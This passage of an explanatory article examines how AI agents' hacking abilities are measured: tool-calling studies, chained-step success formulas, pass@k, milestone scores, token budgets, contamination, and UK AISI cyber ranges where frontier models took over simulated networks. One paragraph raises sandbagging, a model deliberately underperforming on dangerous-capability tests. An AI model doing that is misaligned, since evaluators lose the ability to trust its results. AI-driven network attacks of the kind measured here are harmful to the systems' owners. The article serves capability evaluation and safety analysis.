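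Deng and colleagues tested their distinction by trying to fix each kind of failure. When they gave one agent the tool documentation it had lacked, its success on the web exercises rose from 27% to 38%. When they added a component that estimates how hard each path will be, complexity barriers fell from 58% to 27% and capability gaps stayed the same. The two kinds of failure therefore seem to have different causes. Changing the software around the same model removed about half of the complexity barriers, so these are evidently not fixed limits of the model.

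### When extra tools hurt

Every agent in the Illinois studies had tools, so the results don't show what tools contribute. *Measuring LLM Tool-Use Efficiency in Cryptographic Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Iordache, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this by giving three models 15 code-breaking puzzles in three settings. In the first, the model could read the puzzle files but had to work out the answer in text. In the second, it could also run Python with the standard library. In the third, the open setting, it could install any software and use the internet, though not to look up solutions. Each model had three attempts per puzzle, each limited to five minutes and 25 steps.

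| Share of attempts that succeeded | Text only | Python | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 6.7% | 40.0% | 24.4% |
| Grok 4.1 | 4.4% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Reasoning | 4.4% | 48.9% | 53.3% |

The ability to run code raised overall success from 5.2% to 43.0%. Many of the puzzles require exact arithmetic on very large numbers, where one wrong digit ruins the answer, and a language model cannot do that reliably by writing text. The effect was this large partly because Iordache mostly selected puzzles where tools were likely to help. It also varied by type of puzzle. Claude 4.5 Haiku solved one classical cipher on every attempt without code, while no model solved any of the three puzzles on stream ciphers and hashes in any setting.

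Open access then lowered the success rate of the weakest reasoner, Haiku, by 15.6 percentage points. Grok 4.1's rate did not change, and that of its reasoning version rose by 4.4 points. Haiku also needed more steps for the puzzles it did solve, and 4.4% of its runs crashed, typically because of conflicting software or a malformed installation command. Iordache concludes that below a threshold of reasoning ability, managing extra tools uses up capacity the model needs for the problem itself.

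The idea is plausible, and it fits OpenAI's advice to offer a model fewer than 20 functions at a time, but 15 puzzles and three models are weak evidence for a general threshold. Haiku fell from 18 successes to 11 in 45 attempts, which could be chance, and the reasoning model gained only two successes. The five-minute limit also penalises time spent installing software. Together, the models solved ten puzzles at least once in the open setting and nine with Python alone, so someone who can make repeated attempts would lose little by offering the extra tools.

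### Is tool calling necessary for an attack?

The case for treating tool calling as a threshold is that an agent cannot attack a computer system without making valid tool calls. An agent can act on the system only through tool calls, and an invalid call has no effect.

The premise about invalid calls is roughly right but too strict, because an agent needs to get its calls right eventually, not every time. A failed call normally returns an error, and the model can try again. In Kovalenko and Redchych's tests, Llama-xLAM-2-8B passed 77% of 200 conversations despite making 166 failed calls across them. A model that adapts well can therefore compensate for some bad calls.

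Whether agents act only through tool calls depends on what counts as a tool call. Google's Gemma 3 models have no built-in function calling, but *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) reports that the 12-billion-parameter version scored 77.3% on BFCL's simple single-turn tasks, and 95.0% on those with several functions to choose from, when a prompt told it to write its calls as ordinary text. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored 0% on the tasks with several functions when it used its built-in function calling and 69.0% when it wrote the calls as text. It also scored zero on every multi-turn category in Kovalenko and Redchych's runs, because the program that reads its output for BFCL found no calls in it.

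Models can also call tools by writing code. Patel and colleagues had their 14 models write short Python programs instead of the usual structured calls, and 11 did at least as well that way. The other three often wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their programs would not run, and GPT-4o's score fell from 81.9% to 55.0%. A low score may therefore reflect the interface more than the model, which is another reason to be cautious about the zeros from 2024. The premise holds only if a tool call means any output that a program can turn into an action. Under that definition, a model released without function calling can still act, because someone else can write the program that reads its text.

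A person can also take the program's place, as the human operator did in the PentestGPT experiment, where GPT-4 called no tools. Software can do the same for a model that gives only broad instructions. Incalmo, for example, translates a model's high-level decisions into commands. Both cases still involve valid calls, but the model doesn't write them.

A model that cannot call tools can still contribute to an attack, but it cannot carry one out unless a person or purpose-built software turns its output into actions. An attack that needs a human operator moves at the operator's speed, occupies that person for as long as it lasts, and requires someone competent enough to follow the model's suggestions. An agent that makes its own calls removes those limits, and one person could run many copies of it at once.

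### Why necessity does not show sufficiency

Even if every agent that carries out an attack unaided can call tools, the evidence suggests that many agents that can call tools can't carry out an attack. OpenChat 3.5 used its tools properly in the first Illinois study but exploited nothing. Most of the failures that Deng and colleagues examined happened to agents that had already made successful tool calls. Code execution did not help Iordache's models with stream ciphers.

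A necessary ability can still look like a threshold for a while. If a model already knows how to solve a problem and lacks only a means of acting, supplying it produces a jump in performance, as it did when Iordache let the models run code. (Iordache changed the models' access to tools and not their skill with them, but the logic applies to both.) The same tools do little for a model that lacks the knowledge or cannot hold a plan.

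This also explains how tool calling could have separated GPT-4 from weaker models in 2024 but does not separate dangerous models from harmless ones today. An 8-billion-parameter model that anyone can download now scores higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the multi-turn part of BFCL. A safety rule that treated competent tool calling as the threshold for danger would cover nearly every recent model, including many that nobody has shown can carry out an attack. Testing for tool calling is more useful for ruling models out, though it would rule out few current ones. If a model cannot produce usable calls in any format, even after evaluators have worked hard to get its best performance, they can reasonably conclude that it will not carry out a multi-step attack by itself.

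## How success is counted, and why it can rise suddenly

Most studies of AI hacking report the percentage of attacks that succeeded. That figure depends on the model and on how many steps an attack takes, how many attempts the model gets, how much text it may process, and whether partial progress counts. Some of these choices can make a steady improvement look like a sudden jump, so they affect where the threshold seems to be.

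### Forty-four steps in a row

In the first Illinois study, one database attack took GPT-4 about 44 function calls. Suppose an attack has 44 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single error ruins the attack. If the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds for the next, the chance of completing the attack is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^{44}.$$

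An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes about 1% of attacks. At 95% per step it completes about 10%, and at 99% about 64%. Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost no successes for a long time and then a steep rise, although accuracy per step increased by only nine percentage points during that rise.

An agent can gain those nine points by adapting to feedback. Suppose it still gets a step right 90% of the time on its first try, but notices every failure and tries once more with the same chance of success. Both tries fail only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, so its reliability per step rises from 90% to 99%. It then completes 64% of attacks instead of 1%, without knowing any more about hacking or writing any better tool calls. If the agent notices only half of its failures, its reliability per step is 94.5% and it completes about 8% of attacks. A tool result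 that looks normal but is wrong, the kind of fault that models handled worst in the ToolMaze experiments, could therefore greatly reduce an agent's chance of completing a long attack.

This somewhat supports the view that GPT-4 stood out in 2024 because it adapted its approach to what a website returned. But anything else that makes each step more reliable, such as better knowledge of the target, would produce the same jump, so a sudden rise in completed attacks is not enough to identify which ability improved.

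The calculation's weak point is that it assumes independence. An agent that misunderstands a website at step 3 will probably go wrong at step 4 as well, and a second try helps little if the first one failed for lack of knowledge. Targets also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its targets and 80% of steps right on the other half. Its average is still 90% per step, but it completes about half of all attacks instead of 1%.

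A real attack can also succeed when some of its steps fail. According to Fang and colleagues, GPT-4 completed the 44-call database attack in four of five runs. If any failed call had ended the attack, that success rate would have required about 99.5% reliability per call. But about six of the calls were dead ends, and GPT-4 recovered from them. The formula therefore helps explain why long tasks magnify small differences between models, but it predicts actual success rates poorly.

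### How success falls as tasks get longer

The research organisation METR has tested this kind of decline on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It timed people on the tasks and then estimated, for each AI agent, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a very simple model fits the results fairly well. The agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, where a minute means the amount of work a person would do in that time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

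$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the agent's half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. High reliability is only possible on much shorter tasks: about a third of the half-life for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR's estimates were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. That is a quarter instead of a third, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

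The good fit suggested to Ord that long tasks consist of many subtasks that all have to succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. This may be because people are better at repairing their mistakes, or because the human figures combined strong and weak participants, which would produce a similar curve.

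Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the timescale and $k$ describes how the risk of failure changes. The risk is constant if $k = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. In February 2026 this persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to give up the constant rate. On the new model, agents do better on very long tasks than their half-life implies, and worse on short ones. Nobody knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give answers that differ by a factor of 20.

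The risk may not actually fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like these are compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, averaging them together makes the risk appear to fall. Running the same task several times helps to separate the explanations, because repeated runs of any one task tend to end the same way when tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

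Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. In four experiments, two openly available reasoning models were less accurate on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists the models had to read. If attacks work the same way, testing an agent on isolated steps will overestimate how well it performs those steps during a long attack.

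Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the reason models lose accuracy. They began with the chained-steps formula and turned it around, so that it gives the number of steps $H$ that a model can complete with probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% reliable on each step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5% reliability, it has the same chance on a task of about 138 steps. The length of the task doubles, even though a test of single steps would barely show the half-point gain. Like the 44-step example, this assumes that steps are independent and that the model never corrects an error.

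The experiment removed any need for knowledge or planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned a number to common five-letter words. On every turn it received a word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model in this part of the study, Qwen3-32B, was getting the whole sequence right less than half the time.

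The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history of earlier answers so that it contained more or fewer errors. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made, and larger models did this too. Models trained to reason at length before answering did not have this problem. GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 steps in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

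Adding numbers is far simpler than attacking a network, and the score gave no credit for correcting a mistake. Still, the experiment shows that models with almost the same accuracy on one step can differ enormously over many steps. It also suggests that reasoning before acting, which many newer models do, may be one reason besides hacking skill that agents have improved quickly at long attacks since 2024.

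### One attempt or five

Pass@1 is the success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks solved at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, then over $N$ tasks

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right].$$

In the first Illinois study, GPT-4 had a pass@1 of 42.7%. If it had had the same chance of success on every website, its pass@5 would have been $1 - 0.573^5$, or about 94%, which is 14 of the 15 sites. The measured pass@5 was 73.3%, or 11 sites, because six sites accounted for 25 of the 32 successes. GPT-4 succeeded on every attempt at two sites and on none at four others. Extra attempts don't raise pass@5 on sites where a model always succeeds or has no chance.

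In the same 75 attempts, GPT-4 succeeded all five times on only two of the 15 sites, so a measure that required consistent success would have given a much less alarming 13%. That would be the right measure for a company deciding whether to rely on an agent.

Fang and colleagues justified using pass@5 by saying that one success is enough for an attacker, but this holds only if failed attempts go unnoticed and do little to hinder the attacker. That is always true on a sandboxed website. On a real network, a failed attempt may lock an account or alert the defenders, and the attacker may not get four more. However, an attacker who doesn't mind which target falls can make far more than five attempts. With a 1% success rate, 100 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. A model that looks harmless on pass@1 could therefore be useful for attacking many poorly defended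 targets but nearly useless against one particular well-defended target.

### Credit for partial progress

A milestone score gives credit for each stage an agent completes, so it can distinguish an agent that fails at the start from one that fails near the end. If the first Illinois study had counted attempting the right kind of attack as a milestone, OpenChat 3.5, which scored zero, would have reached it in about 25% of its runs.

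*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) applied this approach to a much harder target. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, all reported in 2024 or later. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the fix that V8's developers made, and it has 300 turns to develop a working exploit. The benchmark divides this work into 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code, through causing a crash and gaining limited control of memory, to running any code the attacker chooses. A program checks each capability, so an agent can't earn credit just by claiming success. For example, the program puts a random secret in memory and tests whether the exploit can retrieve it.

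The eight publicly available models routinely reached the flawed code and caused crashes, but in the main test none of them managed to run code of its choice. GPT-5.5 came closest, on a single flaw. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not publicly available, reached the final stage on 18 of the 41 flaws.

Pass/fail scoring would have given eight models zero and the ninth 44%, much like the pattern in 2024. The milestones show that the public models had already completed part of the attack, and that most of them stopped at the same obstacle, the barrier that confines an attack to one part of the browser's memory. This helps in estimating how much further the next model has to go. But milestones differ in difficulty and harm, so a model that completes half of them is not necessarily halfway to a successful attack.

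### Are sudden abilities real?

Fang and colleagues wrote that the drop from GPT-4 to the weaker models agreed with earlier work on how abilities depend on a model's size. They cited a 2022 paper by Wei, Tay and colleagues. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. According to a 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues list 137 examples.

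Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design or training method might be the cause, but a later Google model of the same general kind exceeded chance at 540 billion parameters.

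Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that researchers create most of these jumps by the way they score the answers. Suppose an answer is $L$ tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L.$$

This is the same formula as for the 44-step attack. As models grow, $p$ can rise smoothly while accuracy stays near zero and then shoots up. (They note that tokens are not really independent, but the formula still resembles the published curves.)

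"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the choice of metric can make steady improvement look sudden, using arithmetic problems and the GPT-3 family. Rescoring the same answers by how many tokens were wrong turned the jump into a smooth improvement. Adding more test questions showed that even the small models scored above chance, though their scores had been too low for a small test to distinguish from zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 benchmarks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The paper also produced apparent sudden abilities in image models by choosing a harsh enough metric.

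The point about small tests also applies to the zeros from 2024. A model that succeeds in 2% of attempts will score zero in 75 independent attempts about 22% of the time. A zero for one open-weight model is therefore weak evidence that it had no ability. Chance is much less likely to explain all eight zeros.

Wei and colleagues had already considered the metric as an explanation for the jumps and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". They argued that it does not explain why the quality of the intermediate steps suddenly rises above chance, and that sudden improvements also appear on tasks where the model only has to pick an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues have a good reply to the second objection, which is that picking an answer is also scored as all or nothing. When they instead scored Google's LaMDA models on the probability assigned to the correct option, the jumps disappeared.

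The choice of metric probably explains many of the reported jumps, but some remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on two large sets of exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the models' overall error at predicting text fell below a certain level, even when measured with two continuous metrics. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random seed used in training. Their results on an addition task fell into separate clusters, again with a continuous metric.

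If an ability appears suddenly and unpredictably, a low score today is weak evidence that the next model will lack it. Evaluators then have to test every new model, and perhaps add safeguards before any test shows they are needed. If the underlying skills improve smoothly, evaluators can get some warning by measuring the reliability of individual steps or progress through milestones. The capability threshold would then be a point on a gradual rise, which people choose according to how much risk they accept.

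For hacking, though, a sudden rise can matter even if the metric creates it. A thief who completes 43 of 44 steps may leave with nothing, so counting only completed attacks is close to how the harm itself works. An agent whose reliability per step improves smoothly from 90% to 99% really does go from stealing the data 1% of the time to 64% of the time, at least under the formula's assumptions. The improvement may be predictable to someone who measures the steps and still feel sudden to the victims. (Some incomplete attacks do cause harm, for instance by crashing a system or exposing passwords, so the damage is not entirely all or nothing.)

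Wei and colleagues raise a separate problem for thresholds based on a model's size. Abilities that first appear in large models can later appear in smaller ones with better data or training, so a size limit that covered every dangerous model one year could miss some the next. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not.

### How much text the model may process

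An agent can also fail because the test stops before the agent finishes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how scores depend on the token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write during one attempt. Most of its authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. For the main experiment, the researchers ran six models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They reused the institute's earlier results for cybersecurity, in which ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five attempted The Last Ones, a cyber range with 32 steps. The budget was 50 million tokens for each capture-the-flag attempt and up to 100 million for each attempt at the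 range. By comparison, an average GPT-4 run in the second Illinois study took in about 347,000 tokens. When the history became too long for a model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary.

Models could submit an answer, revise it and submit again. In one condition they received only confirmation that the software had saved their answer, and in the other they received feedback on whether it was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmitting added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On three of the other benchmarks, the feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

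The cybersecurity results come only from runs in which models received feedback on whether they had succeeded, so the study does not measure how much that feedback helped. The advantage can be realistic, since an attacker can often check whether a stolen password works. But an agent on a real network might be unable to check whether the file it has found is the valuable one.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising when they reached the limit. On The Last Ones, three of the five models' scores were still rising at that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score levelled off, probably because the model could do no better, and Mythos Preview's levelled off at a high level of completion.

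"Still rising" can mean rising very slowly, however. McFadyen and colleagues measured the rate of improvement over the last doubling of the budget,

$$g = \frac{y(\text{limit}) - y(\text{limit}/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points. They treated a curve as still rising if $g$ was at least 1, meaning one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. For the capture-the-flag tasks, that requires a gain of only 0.3 points between 25 and 50 million tokens, and two extra successes in 355 runs would be enough. The result does show that the tests had not found the models' maximum scores, but not that a much larger budget would produce much higher ones.

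Larger token budgets helped much more on some tasks than on others. Going from the usual budget to the study's limit added about 12 points on difficult mathematics problems, but 1.3 points or less on the two software benchmarks and the medical one. The extra tokens seem to help most when a model can use them to search, check its work and try something else, and capture-the-flag tasks give it many chances to do so.

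Newer models solved capture-the-flag tasks that older ones could not, and they were more consistent on the tasks they could solve. Both improvements were greatest on the harder tasks. A test with a small budget might miss much of this progress because it would end before the newer models' advantage appeared.

The researchers also used pass@k to compare one long attempt with several short ones at the same total budget, so that each of ten attempts had a tenth of the tokens. On TerminalBench, where agents carry out tasks by typing commands, ten attempts solved 72.0% of tasks and one long attempt solved 65.7%. But the short attempts only did better when the total budget was at least 5 million tokens, and for Claude Opus 4.6 they did worse even at the limit of 10 million. Dividing the budget is counterproductive if each attempt ends before the agent has made progress. The researchers did not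 repeat this comparison for the cybersecurity tasks, so it is unclear how an attacker should divide a budget.

For a capability threshold, the appropriate budget depends on who might misuse the model. Tests with high budgets show what a well-funded group could achieve, and tests with low budgets show what almost anyone could. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve and comparing models only at equal budgets. Evaluators often report too little for this. Of 61 published sources the researchers checked for test conditions, 42 gave no token limit.

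### When the test is in the training data

A score can also be too high if the model saw the answers in training, which is called contamination. This can happen because benchmarks and discussions of them end up on the internet, where AI companies collect training data. The problem is similar to Rohlf's objection that GPT-4 was probably finding public exploits, except that a contaminated model would recall the answers instead of searching for them.

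Training on similar material is a milder form of the problem. GPT-4 succeeded on every attempt at two of the easy websites in the first Illinois study. Fang and colleagues suspected that this was because such attacks are standard teaching examples that probably appeared many times in its training data. That knowledge helps an attacker as much as it raises a test score, whereas memorising the answer to one test does not help against a target the model has never seen.

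ExploitBench is an obvious candidate for contamination because its flaws are public, and Lee and Brumley published the test environments and the full records of the public models' attempts. Less than four months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Concerned about contamination, OpenAI also built an internal version with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. On these newer flaws, Astra ran code of its choice much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

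During the internal test, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an exploit, which it could not have done by recalling published answers. Contamination may have raised its score on the original benchmark, but Astra clearly had a great deal of real ability. The original ExploitBench is now of little use for measuring further progress, since no model can score above 100%. OpenAI's version is internal, which helps protect it from contamination but also makes it harder for outsiders to check.

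Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would instead lower scores. A model that recognised a test of dangerous abilities might do worse than it could, and allowing it more tokens or attempts would not necessarily reveal this. A low score is therefore good evidence of low ability only if evaluators have reason to believe that the model did as well as it could.

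## Which models complete long simulated attacks

The 2024 Illinois studies compared GPT-4 with much weaker models on attacks that took at most about 50 function calls on average. By 2026, evaluators could compare many models that used tools competently, on simulated attacks that would take a human expert about 20 hours. When every model has the same tools and target, differences in the results mostly reflect how each model uses the tools.

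In late 2024, small open-weight models did poorly on 3CB (the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark), a set of hacking tasks for agents, but another study found that open-weight models did as well as a leading proprietary model on simple attacks. These findings are compatible, because larger open-weight models may do better than small ones, and easy attacks reveal little of the difference between stronger and weaker models.

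### The Last Ones

In The Last Ones, a cyber range built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent has to work through 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network, and the designers built in a route to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish.

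Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. It finished in 3 of its 10 runs and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of its attempts at AISI's individual expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

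Other models soon followed. Dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 runs, while Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* puts the figure at 3 of 10. Help Net Security also reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the range, the best two in 6 and 7 of their 10 runs.

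| Model | Complete runs out of 10 | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 or 3 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 6 | – |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 0 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 1 | 17 |
| Most capable US models, summer 2026 | 6 and 7 | 28.5 |

With only ten runs, a model that succeeds in three could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these results can't show whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 in April. Even the rise from three to six could be chance. The average number of steps is more informative because failed runs also contribute to it. By that measure, Kimi K3 was about level with Opus 4.6, although only one of them completed the range.

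A small improvement in per-step reliability might explain these numbers. Under the chained-steps formula, if all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need 96.3% reliability per step to complete 30% of attacks and 98.4% to complete 60%.

But steps are not equally hard, and designers decide what counts as one. A single hard step can stop an agent that would complete dozens of easier ones. Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps, yet Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, when it was already completing The Last Ones. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

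The Last Ones is also easier than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to. It could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

### Is chaining what sets the best models apart?

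One explanation for these results is that the best models are better at chaining, or carrying out many steps that depend on one another. Chaining draws on two of the abilities distinguished earlier, adapting to feedback and holding a plan. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, argued for this view when it introduced *CyScenarioBench*, a benchmark of long attacks. It wrote that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or fix problems they caused themselves.

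CyScenarioBench turns real incidents into scenarios in newly built environments. Some include simulated employees, who vary in how careful they are about security, and monitoring tools that react to the agent's actions. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so they don't end up in training data. It acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are still coarse.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on these scenarios, on 22 short single-skill tasks, and on FrontierCyber, a collection of 226 challenges that use real, current software and hardware. The FrontierCyber targets have no planted flaws, so an agent may have to discover an existing one. Irregular did the work with OpenAI.

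| Success rate | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% | 38% |

The contrast between the first and fourth rows is weaker evidence for chaining than it appears. The two models were almost equally good at single network tasks, while Astra succeeded more than twice as often in the long scenarios. But the single tasks had almost no room to show an improvement, because a model that already scores 94% can gain at most six points.

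Small differences in reliability on single steps could also produce the whole gap. If an attack consisted of 21 independent network tasks, a model that succeeded at 94% of them would complete the attack $0.94^{21} \approx 27\%$ of the time, which matches Sol's score. A model with 97.5% reliability would complete it 59% of the time, which matches Astra's. Astra's measured reliability was 100%, but 22 tasks divided among three skills are too few to distinguish reliably between 97.5% and 100%. The real scenarios are surely not chains of 21 identical tasks, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that Astra could have outscored Sol just by making fewer mistakes at each step, without any separate ability to chain steps together.

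Astra also improved in ways that have little to do with long chains. It solved 86 of the FrontierCyber challenges and Sol solved 34, a larger proportional gain than on the long scenarios. Astra found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile systems. The gain was greatest on the challenges Irregular had rated easy, where success rose from 14% to 63%. It rose from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, and neither model solved any in the "elite" group. (Sol did about equally well on all three of the lower groups, so Irregular's ratings may not be a good guide to what a model finds difficult.)

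Evasion was the exception, as Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection. The two individual tasks Astra never solved must both have been evasion tasks, since it succeeded every time at the other two kinds. Better evasion therefore probably does not explain why it did so much better in the long scenarios. An agent that can complete a long attack but is detected half the time is much more dangerous to a company without security monitoring than to one with a good security team. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

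A better way to isolate chaining is to compare how two models that are equally good at single tasks perform on a long attack. AISI's tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, come close to this. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 narrow security tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps.

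This is some of the best evidence that sustaining a long attack is a separate ability, but AISI urges caution because it tested the models on far fewer ranges than narrow tasks and could not tell why a model stalled. GLM-5.2 may have lost track of a long plan, or it may have lacked the skill for the next step. Evaluators could investigate by starting the model at step 12, with the earlier work done and summarised. If it then completed the step easily, the length of the attack was probably the problem.

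Kimi K3 shows that a model can complete a long attack without being among the best at developing exploits. It finished The Last Ones once in ten runs. But UK AISI and CAISI report that it never reached the final stage of ExploitBench, which requires running code of the model's choice by exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. The most capable models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. An agent can finish The Last Ones by finding and combining weaknesses that the designers planted. An attacker with such an agent would do best against networks whose owners have left similar weaknesses unfixed.

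### Zero Energy

AISI needed a range that would remain difficult for stronger models, so it spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulation of the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. This time nobody planted an attack route for the agent to find. AISI told the agent to gain administrative control of the research part of the network and gave it no further guidance.

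GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs are enough to be fairly confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%.

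GPT-6.2 Astra was also much faster and cheaper to run than its predecessor. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. As *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) points out, this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it, not AI attackers with human ones.

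The test conditions favoured the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public versions, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary user could get them to do. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded to them. AISI also turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates.

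A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers them to have effectively started with a foothold inside the network. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence that the Astra models can take over a fairly secure network from within, but weaker evidence that they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

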